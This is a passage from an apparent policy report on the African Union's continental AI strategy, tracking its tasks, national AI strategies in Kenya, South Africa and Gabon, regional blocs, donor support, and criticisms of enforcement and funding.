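Mataboge's 2026 talks with Vodacom were at a much earlier stage. Telecompaper describes a meeting to "explore avenues" for improving digital infrastructure and AI, with no sign of an agreement, a budget or a deadline. Vodacom operates in eight African markets, so it could help more people get online. It would also fit the strategy's preference for African investment better than Google does, though the British company Vodafone owns most of its shares.

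Mataboge has also discussed AI and fibre networks with Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani. According to Tech and Biz, they talked about the AU's "potential participation" in Project BRIDGE, Nigeria's $2 billion plan for a fibre network that different operators could use. The sums in the AU's own AI work are much smaller.

### Progress on the Commission's tasks

The strategy gives the Commission seven tasks, and the AU is also meant to set up an AI advisory board by the end of 2026 and develop a readiness index. In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, established an Africa AI Council, which iAfrica describes as an advisory body that will steer continental AI strategies. The AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy has a seat on Smart Africa's board, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*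 (2025). But Smart Africa is separate from the AU, so its council is not the advisory board that the strategy calls for, though the AU could still decide that it doesn't need a second body.

None of the tasks is clearly done, though some, such as holding policy dialogues, have no natural end. In the table, "begun" means some part of the AU, not necessarily Mataboge's department, has taken at least one public step. "No public evidence found" means there appears to be no published text or announcement. "Not known" means the statements and news reports described above are inconclusive. In the last two cases, officials may still be working on drafts or sharing documents privately with governments.

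| Task | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | No public evidence found of a text | The AU referred to a plan in April 2025 |
| African-led research on AI risks | Not known | The Addis Ababa communiqué calls for regular risk assessments |
| Policy dialogues | Begun | One in May 2025; no public report found of the second |
| AI in AU partnerships | Begun | G20 AI for Africa Initiative |
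| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Not known | The May 2025 dialogue covered regulation, but the AU did not present it as this conference |
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | Begun | An AU advisory group on the subject first met in March 2025 and may be the same body |
| Financing | Begun | An AI for Africa Fund was under exploration in September 2025, with no public amount |
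| Inventory of AI research centres | Not known | None in the statements above |
| AI advisory board | No public evidence found | Smart Africa's council is a separate body |
| African AI readiness index | Not known | AUDA-NEPAD's proposed dashboard would also track countries' progress |

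## Have member states turned the strategy into national policy?

Some member states have, but probably not most. At least 14 of the AU's 55 members have a national AI strategy or a draft of one, and six of those had a strategy before the AU adopted its own. Foreign donors and UN agencies provided most of the documented help in Kenya and Gabon, two of the newer cases.

### How many countries have a strategy

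According to the annex to the African Union's strategy, six countries had stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. That number seems to have more than doubled within a year. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 countries as of July 2025, adding Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zambia to the original six.

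However, the list of 13 includes draft policies as well as finished strategies. Soon after the AU published its strategy, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, counted at least eight countries with adopted strategies and five more with drafts finished or under way. That also makes 13, so most of the apparent growth probably comes from counting drafts. The clearer change is that some governments have since finished their documents. Kenya published its strategy in March 2025 and Nigeria followed in September.

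*The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls Kenya the 16th African country with a national AI strategy. Four months later, Okolo and Raji counted 13, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of a strategy. Adding Gabon's 2026 draft brings the totals to at least 14 and 17 countries, or between a quarter and a third of AU members. The figure for late 2026 may be higher, since other governments may also have started drafting strategies.

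Neither count measures laws, and Okolo and Raji describe separate AI legislation in Africa as still in its early stages, with bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya. Four combined Nigerian bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni's *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026) finds that progress is uneven across the continent and that governments pay too little attention to how AI rules and data rules depend on each other.

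Turning the strategy into national policy also requires institutions, and these can lag behind a strategy. Nigeria's government had proposed a National AI Ethics Commission and a steering committee but had set up neither when *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) reviewed the country's rules.

### Kenya's strategy and the AU's

The Kenyan digital ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion. They fit the AU's focus areas fairly well:

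| AU focus area | Kenya's strategy |
|---|---|
| Harnessing benefits | AI in agriculture, health care, education, security and public services |
| Building capabilities | All three pillars, plus AI in school curricula and a skilled workforce |
| Minimising risks | Legal and ethical rules, and safeguards against automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance |
| Stimulating investment | Public and private money, as one of the four enablers |
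| Fostering cooperation | No pillar or enabler of its own |

Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, write that Kenya's approach "mirrors" the AU's, for example in using AI to improve public services. Such similarities are weak evidence of influence, because almost any national AI strategy would cover data, skills and ethics. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Kenyan strategy explicitly refers to the AU's continental AI agenda and strongly emphasises regional and international collaboration. The reference is better evidence, because it shows that Kenya's drafters knew of the AU's work. But they also want Kenya to be Africa's leading AI hub, which puts it in competition with its neighbours.

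It is not clear whether the AU prompted Kenya to write its strategy. Kenya may have begun before the AU adopted its own in July 2024 and added the AU references later. Kenya published its strategy only eight months after the AU's adoption, and by then its team had held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings and run an online survey. The acknowledgments also thank the cabinet secretary for "her" support, but by publication the post was held by a man, William Kabogo, who signed the foreword, so at least part of the text was probably written under a predecessor.

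The help Kenya received is easier to trace. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which led the consultations, names the European Union and the German development ministry as the funders, working through the German agency GIZ. The acknowledgments also thank Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry, but do not mention the AU.

Kenya has since published an implementation roadmap, which the AU does not appear to have done for its own strategy. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Kenyan documents set a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, along with data centres and computing platforms for training local models. The fibre programme had already connected all 47 counties in its first two phases, so the AI strategy deserves little credit for the fibre.

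Funding is the larger problem. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that Kenya's strategy will cost 152 billion shillings, or about $1.18 billion, and that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. Spread over 2025 to 2030, that is roughly $200 million a year, more than three quarters of the AU Commission's 2025 budget. At the November 2025 G20 summit, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion AI for Development initiative, which is less than the cost of Kenya's strategy alone.

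The strategy is not binding, as Inside Privacy notes, but it anticipates further policy on governance and oversight. A commentator quoted by Bizcommunity calls Kenya's current AI regulation fragmented, with several bodies working independently. A national AI policy is one of the strategy's early milestones, so under that plan Kenya still has much of its rule-making ahead.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

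South Africa is Mataboge's home country and hosted the G20's work on AI for Africa, but it has no national AI policy. Its draft policy was open for public comment for only 16 days.

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy for comment in March 2026, and the government gazetted it on 10 April, giving the public until 10 June to respond (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, plausible details that a language model has made up. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the failure had damaged its integrity and credibility. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews,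 *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

Malatsi explained that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026). By September, he had committed to submit a new draft to the cabinet before the financial year ends in March 2027, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. That is months later than the government had promised, and the public can comment only after that, as van Rooyen (2026) explained in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. South Africa will therefore miss Phase 1 of the continental strategy, which ends in 2026, and may still be consulting when the AU holds its mid-term review.

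Parliament has had trouble keeping track of the redraft. In November the officials responsible told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). Committee members are considering a dedicated AI act. An act could impose legal duties on companies and government departments, which a policy usually cannot do, so the delay could eventually lead to stronger rules.

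The false references made it impossible to tell which of the draft's proposals rested on real research, though they do not prove that the proposals were bad. South Africa has more money and more AI specialists than most AU members, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for the errors. Someone should have checked the sources before the cabinet saw the draft. A country can also attract AI investment without a strategy, since Mataboge named South Africa among the four countries that received most of the money for African AI start-ups in early 2025.

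### Gabon and the regional blocs

Gabon has moved much faster. It began work on its strategy with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Gabon : lancement des travaux d'élaboration d'une stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2026). After three days, experts had identified 22 challenges and made 36 recommendations. Two months later, government officials and development partners had reviewed a draft, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*. Because the strategy covers 2026–2030, its first year will be almost over before it is final.

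The workshop's 36 recommendations cover data, skills, computing infrastructure, responsible AI, innovation and public services, according to Gabonactu's *Stratégie IA* (2026). They include human supervision of sensitive AI applications. The experts also identified obstacles within the government: too little equipment, resistance to change, and departments that have trouble sharing data. Gabon has 1,800 km of optical fibre and plans to build a second public data centre in 2027. A strategy can set priorities for this work, but two months is a short time to decide who will pay for it.

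Regional economic communities are also writing AI policy. The East African Community has a draft strategy before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) began consultations on national AI strategies in July 2026 and plans to cover all 21 of its member states, starting with Kenya and Zambia (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). COMESA is also developing frameworks to help its members use AI safely and inclusively (Waitathu, *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*).

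Regional work could save small governments from starting from scratch, but it could also create more documents than officials can follow. Kenya belongs to both blocs, so it may soon have to reconcile two regional texts with the continental strategy and its own national one. The risk of outright contradiction is probably modest, because the continental strategy's acknowledgments list staff from both blocs as contributors.

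### Who has helped governments

The AU's best-known figure for its help to governments is about data policy. In April 2025 the Commission's chairperson said the AU had assisted 22 of the 35 countries that had expressed interest. Mataboge had been in office for three weeks, so nearly all of that work must have happened under her predecessor. Data policy is useful preparation for AI, but the figure does not show how many governments the AU has helped to write an AI strategy.

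Other organisations have left a clearer record:

| Who helped | Whom | How |
|---|---|---|
| AU | 22 member states | Data policy |
| UNESCO | The AU Commission and Kenya | Technical support for the continental strategy; an assessment of Kenya's readiness for AI |
| UNDP | Gabon | Support for the September 2026 workshop |
| European Union and Germany | Kenya | Funding for the national strategy |
| Canada and the United Kingdom | Kenya | Support acknowledged in the national strategy |
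| Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data | Kenya | Public consultations and interviews |
| COMESA | Its 21 member states | Consultations on national strategies |

This division of work is consistent with the continental strategy, which asks development partners to support member states. But donors choose which countries to help, and they can bring their own ideas about regulation. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni trace several outside influences on African AI policy, including the reach of the EU's AI Act and data protection law and the rivalry between the United States and China. The EU helped pay for Kenya's strategy while promoting its own laws as a model. There is no sign that the EU dictated the contents, but a government that paid for the work itself would be freer to reject advice.

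### Enforcement, borrowed ideas and money

The main criticisms of the continental strategy are that the AU cannot enforce it, that it borrows too much from other regions, and that member states budget very little money specifically for AI. Uduimoh and colleagues attribute the first two to a peer-reviewed analysis by Yilma and Wodajo, who argue that the strategy adopts foreign frameworks without adapting them enough to the conditions in which Africans use AI. With so little funding, critics doubt that governments can carry out even Phase 1.

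Okolo and Raji acknowledge that the AU strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but argue that its approach is centred on Africa. The EU law sorts AI systems by level of risk, while the AU strategy groups risks by kind of harm: environmental damage, system faults such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil.

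Both sides may be right, because they are discussing different levels of detail. The strategy's list of harms reflects African concerns, but an official buying an AI system needs more detail. The strategy recommends that governments review their standards for buying AI but does not specify what those standards should contain.

Uduimoh and colleagues wrote 150 test messages, 66 of them modelled on legitimate alerts from Nigerian banks and payment companies, and asked six commercial AI models to label each one safe, suspicious or a scam. Several models labelled most of the legitimate messages suspicious or a scam. A bank using such a model could wrongly restrict its customers' accounts, and common safety tests would not reveal the problem because they contain no Nigerian bank messages. The test set is small and the researchers wrote it themselves, so the exact error rates may not hold for real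 alerts. The general point, that a model can do well on American examples and still fail on Nigerian ones, is persuasive.

The same work suggests that weak enforcement is only part of the problem. In March 2026 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and other financial firms to install automated systems against money laundering. Banks have 18 months to comply and other firms have 24. The order is binding and requires yearly audits once a system is running, but it sets no standard for testing an AI tool before a bank buys it. Legal force alone would not have prevented the errors in the experiment, because a regulator also has to know what to test.

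The main argument for a voluntary strategy is that AU members are too unequal for a single set of duties. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* points to gaps in infrastructure, institutions and data governance that affect which frameworks are feasible. Kenya can publish a costed programme for data centres and local AI models, while Gabon's officials are still trying to get departments to share data. A deadline that suited Kenya could push Gabon into adopting rules it has no staff to enforce.

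This defends the strategy's flexibility well but the AU's record less well, because tailored support only works if governments receive it, and there is little public evidence that the AU has helped any of them write an AI strategy. Countries could also share some duties despite the inequality between them. Uduimoh and colleagues argue that Nigeria lacks test standards because nobody has specified them, not because it lacks money or skills. If so, the AU could draft a short set of tests for banks or hospitals, and each country could add its own languages and examples. Even a government with a small AI budget could use these tests before it buys a system.
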